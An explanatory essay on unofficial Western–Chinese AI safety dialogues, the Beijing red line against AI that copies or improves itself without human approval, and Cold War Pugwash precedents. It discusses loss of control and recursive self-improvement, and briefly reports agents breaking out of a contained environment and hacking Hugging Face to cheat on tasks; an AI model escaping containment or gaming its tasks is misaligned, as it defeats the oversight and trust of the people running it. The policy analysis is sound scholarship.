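# Unofficial Western–Chinese scientist dialogues and the red line on AI that improves itself

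## Track-two dialogues, red lines and AI that improves itself

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where senior computer scientists and governance experts, mostly from China and Western countries, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence without representing their governments. Five took place between October 2023 and April 2026. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreeing that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

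The signatories did not specify whose approval they meant. If an engineer at an AI company gives explicit human approval by starting a training job, the rule permits nearly everything that companies do today. If approval has to come from a regulator, a public authority needs the power to refuse it. Other states may also want a say if the danger crosses borders, as the signatories believe it does.

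### Official and unofficial channels

Diplomats classify talks into numbered tracks according to who takes part. The US State Department's *Formal diplomacy* defines track one as contact between governments through summits, visits, written documents and similar means. Only track one talks can commit a state, either by treaty or by a looser political undertaking that a later government may drop. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), defines track 1.5 as talks between private experts and officials attending in an unofficial capacity, and track two as talks without officials. Neither unofficial track carries as much weight as talks between governments. An official at a track 1.5 meeting can suggest an idea and report the reaction back home, but cannot promise that the ministry will act on it. A professor at a track-two meeting can promise only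 personal actions, such as doing some research, signing a text or telling a minister what the other side thinks.

In practice, the line between unofficial and official dialogue is not always clear. Peter Jones's handbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* counts people very close to their governments, and even officials "acting in their private capacity", among the participants. IDAIS lists an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority, a government agency, as a signatory of its September 2024 Venice statement.

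Ideas from unofficial talks can still reach official texts. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton policy study, compares proposals from unofficial American–Iranian talks with the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. Under the proposals, Iran would stop enriching uranium to 20% and stay at 5% or less, which is roughly what it later accepted. Iran's foreign minister had himself taken part in such talks. The overlap shows how ideas could pass from unofficial talks into an agreement, but it does not prove that they did, since competent negotiators might have found the same compromise unaided. The evidence for AI is thinner. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, says that track-two statements, including the Beijing one, informed later official negotiations. It names no such negotiation, and its footnote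 there cites a paper whose first author works for the organisation that runs IDAIS.

### Who pays, and who signs

Think tanks, universities and small non-profits organise most track-two talks. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, describes a typical programme of off-the-record exchanges on problems that states cannot or will not take up officially. Foundations usually pay for the talks, and the sums are small. Allen and colleagues estimated that ten American funders together spent between $1.2 million and $3.9 million a year on such work from 2002 to 2011.

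IDAIS fits the pattern. Its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, describes itself in *Our mission* as an American non-profit with IDAIS as its flagship, and it takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* grant record shows $450,000 for the dialogues over 2025 and 2026, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $1,167,513 for the Forum's policy work. Local partners share the hosting, and in Beijing the partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, describe the Academy as a quasi-government organisation that builds frontier models with central and municipal money. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so their guide to running such meetings is close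 to a design document for IDAIS. The three expect Chinese participants to have, on average, closer ties to their government than American ones. Those ties may limit what a Chinese scientist can say. They may also make a Chinese signature somewhat better evidence of what officials will tolerate, though no more binding.

USIP's experts point out that privacy lets people leave their talking points behind and try out half-formed ideas. Exposure can also seriously harm a participant at home, where critics may treat the meeting itself as dealing with an adversary. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it. They also suggest publishing a joint text afterwards, because each side may hold back from AI safety measures if it expects the other not to reciprocate. A public text shows both sides that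 experts on the other side share the worry.

The signatories of that text signed as individuals because none of them had authority to sign for a state, and few could sign even for their employer. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, but his signature did not bind China. Guest and colleagues warn organisers to make such limits clear from the start, so that trust survives when a participant's institution does the opposite of what the participant endorsed.

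### Red lines and loss of control

In AI governance, a red line is something an AI system must never do, or must never be able to do, whatever the benefit. The phrase has a different meaning in ordinary diplomacy, where it refers to a concession that a party refuses to make. The Beijing sentence concerns ability, whereas participants in the 2025 Shanghai meeting called for red lines on actions that AI must never take. A model that could build its own successor but never tried would cross a red line on ability but not one on actions.

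A machine cannot be party to an agreement, so somebody has to answer for it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines to constrain the people and organisations behind AI as well as the systems. Zeng is also a Beijing signatory. The Beijing group proposed its list as a way to coordinate internationally, which makes sense if each developer will hold back only when it can see that the others are too.

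The red line on self-improvement is meant to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that once models are more capable than the people who train them, people have by definition lost the ability to impose their will. This does not necessarily follow, since boards use audits, rules and the power to dismiss to direct managers who know far more than they do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports the findings of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, argues more carefully that as AI does more of the research, fewer people follow it closely enough to notice a fault, and faster progress leaves less time to act on one. Martin also uses "loss of control" more loosely, for an incident in summer 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke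 out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on assigned tasks.

### How developers make a new model

Researchers developing a new model start with ideas for changes to the data, the network's design or the training method that might give a better result. They write code to try these ideas, run small experiments and keep what works. In the main training run, thousands of chips may then work for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Staff test the finished model for ability and for dangerous behavior, and the company decides whether to release it.

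AI can take over some of this work more easily than the rest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reviews each research step in turn. On ideas, it cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two proposals would score better on standard tests, and in some cases beat human experts. AI has advanced furthest in coding. The paper found little data on running experiments. AI can watch a job for signs of failure, but engineers still have to improvise during a large training run, partly by feel. AI already helps analyse results by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs.

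Developers also use AI in the later steps. Toner and colleagues describe them using language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade other models' answers. One company employee told their workshop that he had generated around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built by hand. Choosing what to work on is still the part that depends most on people. *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is well behind them at picking goals.

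Release is a different kind of step because it requires only the authority to decide, not research skill. It is also a poor stage at which to control self-improvement. Toner and colleagues found that company researchers often work with a new model before the public sees it, so the model may already have helped build the next one by the time anyone reviews its release. A rule about successor models (new models of similar or greater ability that an existing AI system helps create) therefore has to take effect before the training run.

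### Assistance, automated research and recursive self-improvement

AI assistance means that a researcher asks a model for code or an analysis, checks it and continues working. Some observers consider this no more significant than the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Automated AI research means that AI systems carry out the research and engineering themselves, from a single experiment up to the whole research process. Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the work that produces a better AI, which then does the same work better.

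Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Saving effort at one stage need not shorten the whole cycle by much. If writing code takes 40% of the time between one model and the next, and AI makes it ten times faster, the cycle still takes 64% as long as before, because the other 60% has not changed. For the loop to speed up, AI has to shorten the slow steps too, and some of those are limited by chips rather than by people. There is already some acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's test scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with code.

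Researchers do not use the term consistently. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to any process in which AI helps with its own development and the improved AI then helps more, which would include a good deal of assistance. In China, thirty-five researchers have mapped five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that improves its own code, not the weights of a newly trained model. That agent, AIDE², rewrote itself over eight days without human intervention and found seven successive improvements.

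The AIDE² run shows that the word "approval" is ambiguous. People started the run, so in one sense they approved it, but nobody approved the seven rewrites individually. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic test evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide on deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey concern systems with a human on the loop, where it is hardest to tell whether anyone has given explicit approval, and to what.

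### Who could hold the authority to approve

By default, the company decides whether to train a successor model. It knows the system best and can stop a run within minutes. But it has a conflict of interest, and outsiders know little of what it sees. Toner and colleagues found that public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Competition makes matters worse. Martin compares the leading American developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too, but none will do so alone.

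A national regulator could make the decision in place of the competing companies, at least for those under its own law. The Beijing signatories asked governments to register large training runs and the most capable models, which would let officials see what companies are building and give them some means of halting it. The Venice statement, printed in the magazine Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, comes closer to requiring approval, because developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines. However, a regulator has no power over companies outside its country's jurisdiction, and a government that fears falling behind a rival has much the same reason to approve the work as the company had to pursue it.

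That leaves a body in which several states have a say. In the Beijing text, an international audit would determine whether each country's rules meet a global standard, and access to world markets would depend on the result. In the Venice text, as Noema gives it, an international body would ensure that states adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response). Both schemes have the common body supervise national regulators. In its strongest form, shared approval authority would let one state delay or refuse a training run in another, a power that neither scheme spells out. Weaker forms might give a foreign government notice before a run begins, or a hand in writing the test that the home regulator applies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank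 IFP, recommends something like the second of these weaker forms, in which Washington would use its official AI dialogue with Beijing to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

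## What scientists' dialogues achieved during the Cold War

To justify their proposals, the Beijing signatories wrote in the statement published by IDAIS that in the depths of the Cold War, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear ...". Nobody can know whether a nuclear war would have broken out without that coordination, but historians can check whether scientists who met across the divide changed what governments believed, and whether those governments then acted differently as a result.

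### Pugwash and the idea of an epistemic community

The best-known of these meetings, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of nuclear war and called for an end to the arms race. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, offered to pay for a conference if the scientists held it in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where he was born. Twenty-two attended in July 1957, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, and the conferences have continued ever since. Members take part as individuals, as they do at IDAIS. They meet behind closed doors and brief journalists only at the end, the Russian outlet Scientific Russia reports. The first Soviet group included working scientists and an administrator from the presidium of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

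The conferences were always short of money. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that the American branch thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, about $410,000 in 2019 prices, and in most years made do with roughly half that. Eaton, a sponsor, was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. Pugwash eventually dropped him and struggled to find a replacement.

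Political scientists have a theory of how such a small group could influence a superpower. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a volume of case studies, defines an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and practices aimed at a common problem. Officials need such experts to interpret the facts when they face a problem they do not understand and success depends on what other states do. Experts who do this well may gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, where their views outlast any one decision. If members of one network advise two rival governments, those governments may develop compatible goals. Haas does not claim that experts can override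 power. One study in the volume found that economists planning the post-war order could agree only on matters that politicians were not fighting over.

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applied Haas's theory of epistemic communities to nuclear weapons. No leader had fought a war between two nuclear-armed sides, so leaders relied on experts' theories and abstract models for their expectations of one. The experts Adler studied were Americans, who developed the idea of arms control at home before it spread to other countries. Pugwash was therefore not, at the start, a single epistemic community in Haas's sense. The Soviet participants may have shared the Americans' wish to avoid war, but many did not share their beliefs about which weapons made war more likely.

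### The argument against missile defences

In the 1960s both superpowers were trying to build anti-ballistic missiles, which destroy incoming missiles before they land. Although these weapons were defensive, a number of American scientists had come to object to them for two reasons.

One reason was that a defence could lead the other side to build more warheads. If a country believes that 100 of its warheads must get through to deter an attack, and its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the easiest response is to have 200. The rival then faces twice as many warheads and has a reason to enlarge both its defence and its own arsenal. The other reason was that defences could encourage a first strike in a crisis. A defence that would fail against a full attack might still cope with the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit. If both sides have such defences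 and both expect war, each gains by striking first.

In 1964, American scientists proposed to Soviet colleagues a treaty limiting missile defences. Von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), writes that two of the scientists who heard them later helped persuade the Soviet government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy. Persuasion took repeated contact. Rani Martin (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, writes that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Soviet scientists could have read the argument in American journals, but the writers there had American interests in mind. In person, the Americans could explain what the Soviet Union stood to gain,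 and could try again if the first attempt failed.

Three years later the Soviet leadership still rejected the argument. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and raised the subject of missile defences. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons caused the world's tension much more than defences did, according to the American record, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Johnson then had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, make the case over lunch. A photo caption published by the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" on that occasion.

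The subject was less settled in Moscow than Kosygin let on. In another document at the National Security Archive, an American official recorded a conversation with a Soviet diplomat, who thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of privately to Kosygin. The diplomat indicated that there had been a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which diplomats struggled because opponents of an agreement, evidently the military, could raise technical arguments that diplomats were unable to dispute. A physicist of Artsimovich's standing could dispute them, which is the kind of opening Haas describes, though the document does not show that any scientist used it.

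By then, Soviet scientists and officers were disagreeing in front of foreigners. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them, and political leaders heard about the quarrel. Soviet officials attended a smaller American–Soviet study group that December. The topics that the Soviet side proposed for one American–Soviet meeting included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin", according to an agenda also held at the National Security Archive.

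Soviet leaders delayed formal talks by linking them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East, according to a State Department history. In August 1968, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of the announcement that talks would begin, and negotiators did not meet until November 1969. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. They cut this to one site each in 1974, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

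### How much of the treaty was the scientists' doing

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), makes the fullest case that the dialogues were decisive on the Soviet side. He argues that Soviet Pugwash members had access to the few leaders who made the decision, that those leaders came to understand the American argument while the scientists were pressing it, and that no other motive was strong enough to explain the result.

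The last of these is the weak point. Rani Martin examined the case step by step and found strong evidence that the talks changed Soviet scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that the scientists then changed their government's. Few records show scientists appealing directly to leaders, although Soviet secrecy would have hidden such appeals. Leaders could also have heard the argument from American officials, as Kosygin did. Soviet negotiators did adopt the American reasoning, but perhaps only because their counterparts understood it. The leadership also wanted an arms-control success. If its technical advisers had already concluded that missile defences would not work, it could get that success by giving up something of little value. Martin thinks this explanation is about as likely as Evangelista's.

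The treaty's contribution to preventing war is even less certain. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had near-term plans for a defence against a full-scale attack, so in Martin's view the limits changed little. The larger benefit was probably diplomatic, since the treaty was part of the first bilateral arms-control agreement between the two powers and made later negotiations easier. Together, this evidence suggests that scientists spread a good argument to people who could use it, and may have influenced one decision that leaders were already inclined to make. This is a more modest claim than the one in the Beijing statement.

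### Seismic stations near the test sites

Scientists played a more practical part in the dispute over nuclear testing. In 1958 American, British and Soviet experts, sent by their governments, agreed in Geneva on a network of monitoring stations to verify a test ban. As soon as diplomats took over the talks, the American delegation produced new data suggesting that the network would have to be larger. Soviet officials, who had kept their own scientists under tight political supervision, found it hard to believe that a government would change its position on scientific grounds alone. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, partly because American weapons laboratories argued that instruments outside the Soviet Union could not tell small underground tests from earthquakes.

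Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped his country's nuclear tests in August 1985, hoping Washington would follow. A month later Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist with personal access to Gorbachev, suggested to von Hippel that Moscow might let outsiders install seismic instruments on Soviet soil. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had its own plan to do this. The Soviet foreign ministry found the plan unacceptable, so its supporters went through the Academy of Sciences instead. Von Hippel, who took part in the negotiations, describes visiting the foreign minister in April 1986 and getting tea, cookies and polite statements. He then went to see Velikhov, who began by asking whether the visitors had any good ideas.

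They settled the matter at a workshop in Moscow the following month. Two rival proposals needed the American government's cooperation, which it was not offering. The NRDC could commit at once, so it raised the money and ran the American side, using a design by a seismologist at the US Geological Survey. The agreement called for stations around the main test sites in both countries. Less than two months after the workshop, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

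Pentagon officials opposed the project. One of them later openly explained that the administration's main public objection to a complete test ban was that nobody could verify it, and the NRDC was trying to prove that verification was possible. The stations did not bring about a test ban, and both countries went on to test again. But the data were useful for designing a monitoring network, and the arrangement showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments on its territory even before it signed the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Von Hippel thinks the project had more political effect than Gorbachev's moratorium. He is hardly neutral, but this case requires less inference than the missile-defence one because anyone could see that the instruments were there.

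The same partners went further in July 1989, when the Soviet navy let NRDC physicists place a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. In about 20 minutes of measurement, it detected clear signs of uranium and plutonium through some eight centimetres of steel. The test was easy because the launcher was unshielded and stood in the open. But the American government was arguing at the time that limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea were impossible to verify, and the measurements gave the two groups evidence against that claim.

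### State control and the difficulty of proof

The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could travel to Pugwash, watched them there and, especially in the early years, hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. It had relaxed its control by the time the conferences discussed missile defences, but it still monitored the delegation, and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. Western scientists had good reason to wonder whether their Soviet colleagues were giving their own opinions or following instructions. Evangelista finds the same facts more encouraging, because an agent who reports to the leadership can also pass on the arguments he hears.

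Greater freedom brought a different problem, because Soviet scientists could now sincerely support proposals that did not reflect Soviet policy. In May 1988 Roald Sagdeev, a leading Soviet space scientist, did so when he signed a joint proposal with American colleagues to ban nuclear reactors in Earth orbit. The Soviet engineers who built such reactors replied through the state news agency, then sent a delegation to the United States to offer the reactors for sale.

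Much of the evidence for influence comes from people who were involved in the talks or wished them well. According to the literature review that Karnofsky summarises, Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a founder of Pugwash, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. He may have meant it, or he may have been polite. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, which later backed IDAIS's organiser. Abrams (2001), in *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, finds the argument powerful, but many other observers credit President Ronald Reagan's military build-up with changing Soviet policy. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) consider historians' knowledge of what Pugwash did far from complete. Scholars study Pugwash because it is famous, so its record is little help in judging how often an ordinary dialogue achieves anything.

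### When the talks seem to have mattered

Where the dialogues plausibly influenced policy, scientists on at least one side had access to policymakers. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov held high posts in a system where a few men decided arms policy, and Velikhov could talk to Gorbachev. Rani Martin therefore doubts that Pugwash is much of a guide to dialogues whose members lack such connections or meet too rarely to trust each other.

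Access to a government was of little use once it had made up its mind. From 1983 Velikhov and his colleagues tried to do in reverse what the Americans had done in the 1960s, by persuading Washington, through American scientists, that Reagan's plan for defences in space was a mistake. In 1986 they published a book showing how cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Von Hippel judges that their direct effect on the American debate was negligible. The book was more useful in the Soviet Union, where it gave Gorbachev grounds for announcing that he would not build a matching system, and he had good reason to welcome advice that saved him the expense.

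The remaining condition is a means of checking compliance, and two agreements from 1972 show why it matters. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature that year, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind the front of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Soviet physicians repeated the story to American scientists on a visit in 1988. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. The Soviet Union also broke the other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. But American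 satellites photographed the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government conceded the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

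## The first Western–Chinese meetings on AI risk, up to 2023

Chinese and American experts began regular unofficial talks on AI and weapons in October 2019, four years before IDAIS. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, convenes them with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds, held in Beijing, in Munich and, after the pandemic stopped travel, online. Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua centre, had been a vice foreign minister of China. John Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. People with such careers can usually get officials to listen, as the more influential Soviet scientists could.

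The teams discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how human oversight could stop such weapons from escalating a conflict, what data developers may train them on, and what the two countries should do about international norms. Fu thought a complete ban on autonomous weapons was not achievable for the time being. Her side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that negotiators could specify how much human involvement each level needs. Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under human oversight or control.

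The talks have continued, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports a later understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The teams also found that they needed a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in February 2024, they compared the definitions each government had published for six terms, including "autonomy and automation", without trying to agree on common ones. Experts needed several years of talks to get that far on "autonomy", so a phrase such as "improve themselves" is unlikely to be easier to define. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds and three reports on terminology by June 2026. Delegation members have also published research, such as Sisson's *Steps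 toward AI governance in the military domain*.

Brookings says the teams worked discreetly, in part to give their governments the confidence to talk directly. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed an official dialogue on AI, and a year later they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts may have helped, but both governments had their own reasons to keep machines out of that decision. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the talks, makes a modest case for them. He says that serving officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, and that a government can disown any idea that comes out of unofficial talks.

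In their guide for organisers, Guest and colleagues suggest that AI safety dialogues avoid military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. An accident with an uncontrollable system, by contrast, could hurt everyone. A series of workshops on AI ethics and governance had also brought Eastern and Western participants together since 2019, but it was not mainly about catastrophic risks.

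### Companies and Chinese experts in Geneva

In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice, in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works on conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, convened the meetings. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, so the headline of Il Sole 24 Ore's account, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, is misleading. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

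The participants talked about misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need for more investment in safety research. They also discussed proposals connected with the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, and the summit that Britain was preparing for November. According to DailyAI, one participant said that nobody could set international standards for AI safety without agreement among "this set of actors". But the Western side could report what its own companies might accept, while nobody from China's largest AI companies was there to do the same. Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend.

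An unnamed negotiator said that the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the meetings. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) says that the talks had official support, but the briefings alone do not show this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. The participants planned further talks on how to align AI systems with laws and social norms, and none of these accounts mentions a joint text. All of the accounts rely on the same newspaper investigation, so there is no way to tell whether anyone in Geneva discussed AI that improves itself.

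### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023, the same month as the second Geneva meeting, and its participants published what they had agreed. Four scientists convened it. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell headed the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, which is easy to confuse with Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit days after the statement appeared. The date often given for the meeting, 31 October, is the date of the announcement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists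 from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), issued that day, places the meeting "earlier this month".

Nineteen people signed, including four who held posts in China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The signatories listed no affiliation with the companies that had gone to Geneva.

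Their statement starts with dangers that were already close, such as convincing misinformation and, perhaps soon, help for terrorists trying to build weapons of mass destruction. It then warns of a serious risk that future systems "may escape human control altogether", and says that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. The signatories asked governments to do the following:

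- require registration of models above a certain level of capability before anyone creates, sells or uses them, including open-source copies and models derived from them;
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents;
- make developers of the most advanced models submit to independent audits of their information security and the safety of their models;
- make developers share risk assessments with the authorities, along with predictions of how their systems will behave, which the authorities could later compare with what happened.

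They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. This was the only figure in the text, which did not define the "certain capability threshold" for registration by a number or by describing the abilities that would count.

### Red lines without a list

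The Ditchley signatories recommended "defining clear red lines" but did not define any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to ensure that this remained possible. The statement mentions copies only when it calls for registering open-source copies and shutting down copies of a system, and neither passage concerns a model's ability to copy itself. The statement also does not mention models that improve themselves or help build their successors, though they would fall under its general warning about losing control. The participants in the next meeting drew a red line for such models in the Beijing statement of March 2024.

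Ditchley contributed an early version of the approval rule. In the English text, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. The Chinese text is firmer, saying that developers must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval (*pizhun*, the ordinary word for official permission). An English reader could take the rule as a duty to persuade an official, with no stated consequence for failing, while a Chinese reader would understand that the official can refuse. The translators may not have intended any difference, and Russell did not want a weak rule, since he said in the announcement that developers who could not show their systems were safe "cannot build or deploy" them. The Chinese wording also matches existing practice. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues,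 2025) notes, in a review of earlier research, that China already licenses certain AI systems.

Both language versions of the statement call for developers of the most advanced models to prove safety during training and again before deployment. Bengio went further in his own remarks, asking developers to demonstrate safety before they train a system. The difference matters for successor models, because a regulator who first sees the evidence halfway through a training run would have to stop a run on which the company has already spent a great deal of money. Registration would come earlier, since it applies to the creation of a model, but it only informs the government. Guest and colleagues, whose guide came out on the same day as the statement, suggested that dialogues discuss licensing the most advanced training runs, which would let a government refuse a run at the start. Fynn Heide helped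 to write that guide and also signed the statement at Ditchley, so at least one participant knew of the stronger option.

The proposed regulators were domestic. States would cooperate on shutting systems down and take part in an "international coordination process". The statement does not describe this process further or give any country a say over training in another.

### From FAR.AI to the Safe AI Forum

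The four convenors lent their names to the meeting. FAR.AI, a small American non-profit that researches AI safety, organised and ran it with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's staff in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). FAR.AI developed the event with Heide and Conor McGurk, who later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The Forum began as a "fiscally sponsored project", meaning that an established charity received and managed its money while it lacked charitable status of its own.

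The Safe AI Forum was still in that position at the Venice meeting in September 2024. FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of that year, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete. The dates are compatible because the two teams began transferring the work only after the Forum had its own non-profit status. The two organisations remain close, and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a Ditchley signatory, sits on the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

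The public funding records are incomplete and don't show who paid for the Ditchley meeting. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, which its partner foundation, Good Ventures, lists without dates. Support from the Packard Foundation fell from $300,000 in 2025 to $150,000 in 2026. Critics in either country could hold the Forum's reliance on American foundations against it, much as anticommunists held Cyrus Eaton's money against Pugwash.

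### What governments signed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, a day after the Ditchley announcement, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK Government (2023) called it a world first and said that the signatories had recognised an urgent need to understand and jointly manage the risks of advanced AI. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the Declaration acknowledged concerns about human rights, privacy and fairness, as well as possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. The governments thus came fairly close to the scientists' view of the danger, although they did not call it a threat to humanity's existence.

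They were much further apart on what to do. The Declaration has no compulsory registration, no red lines, no duty to prove that a system is safe and no minimum share of research spending. It does not mention AI that improves itself. Governments promised to cooperate and build a shared scientific understanding, but each remained free to choose its own rules. Concern about risk was easier to agree on. When Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries, they found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding common ground, but the Declaration supports the same conclusion.

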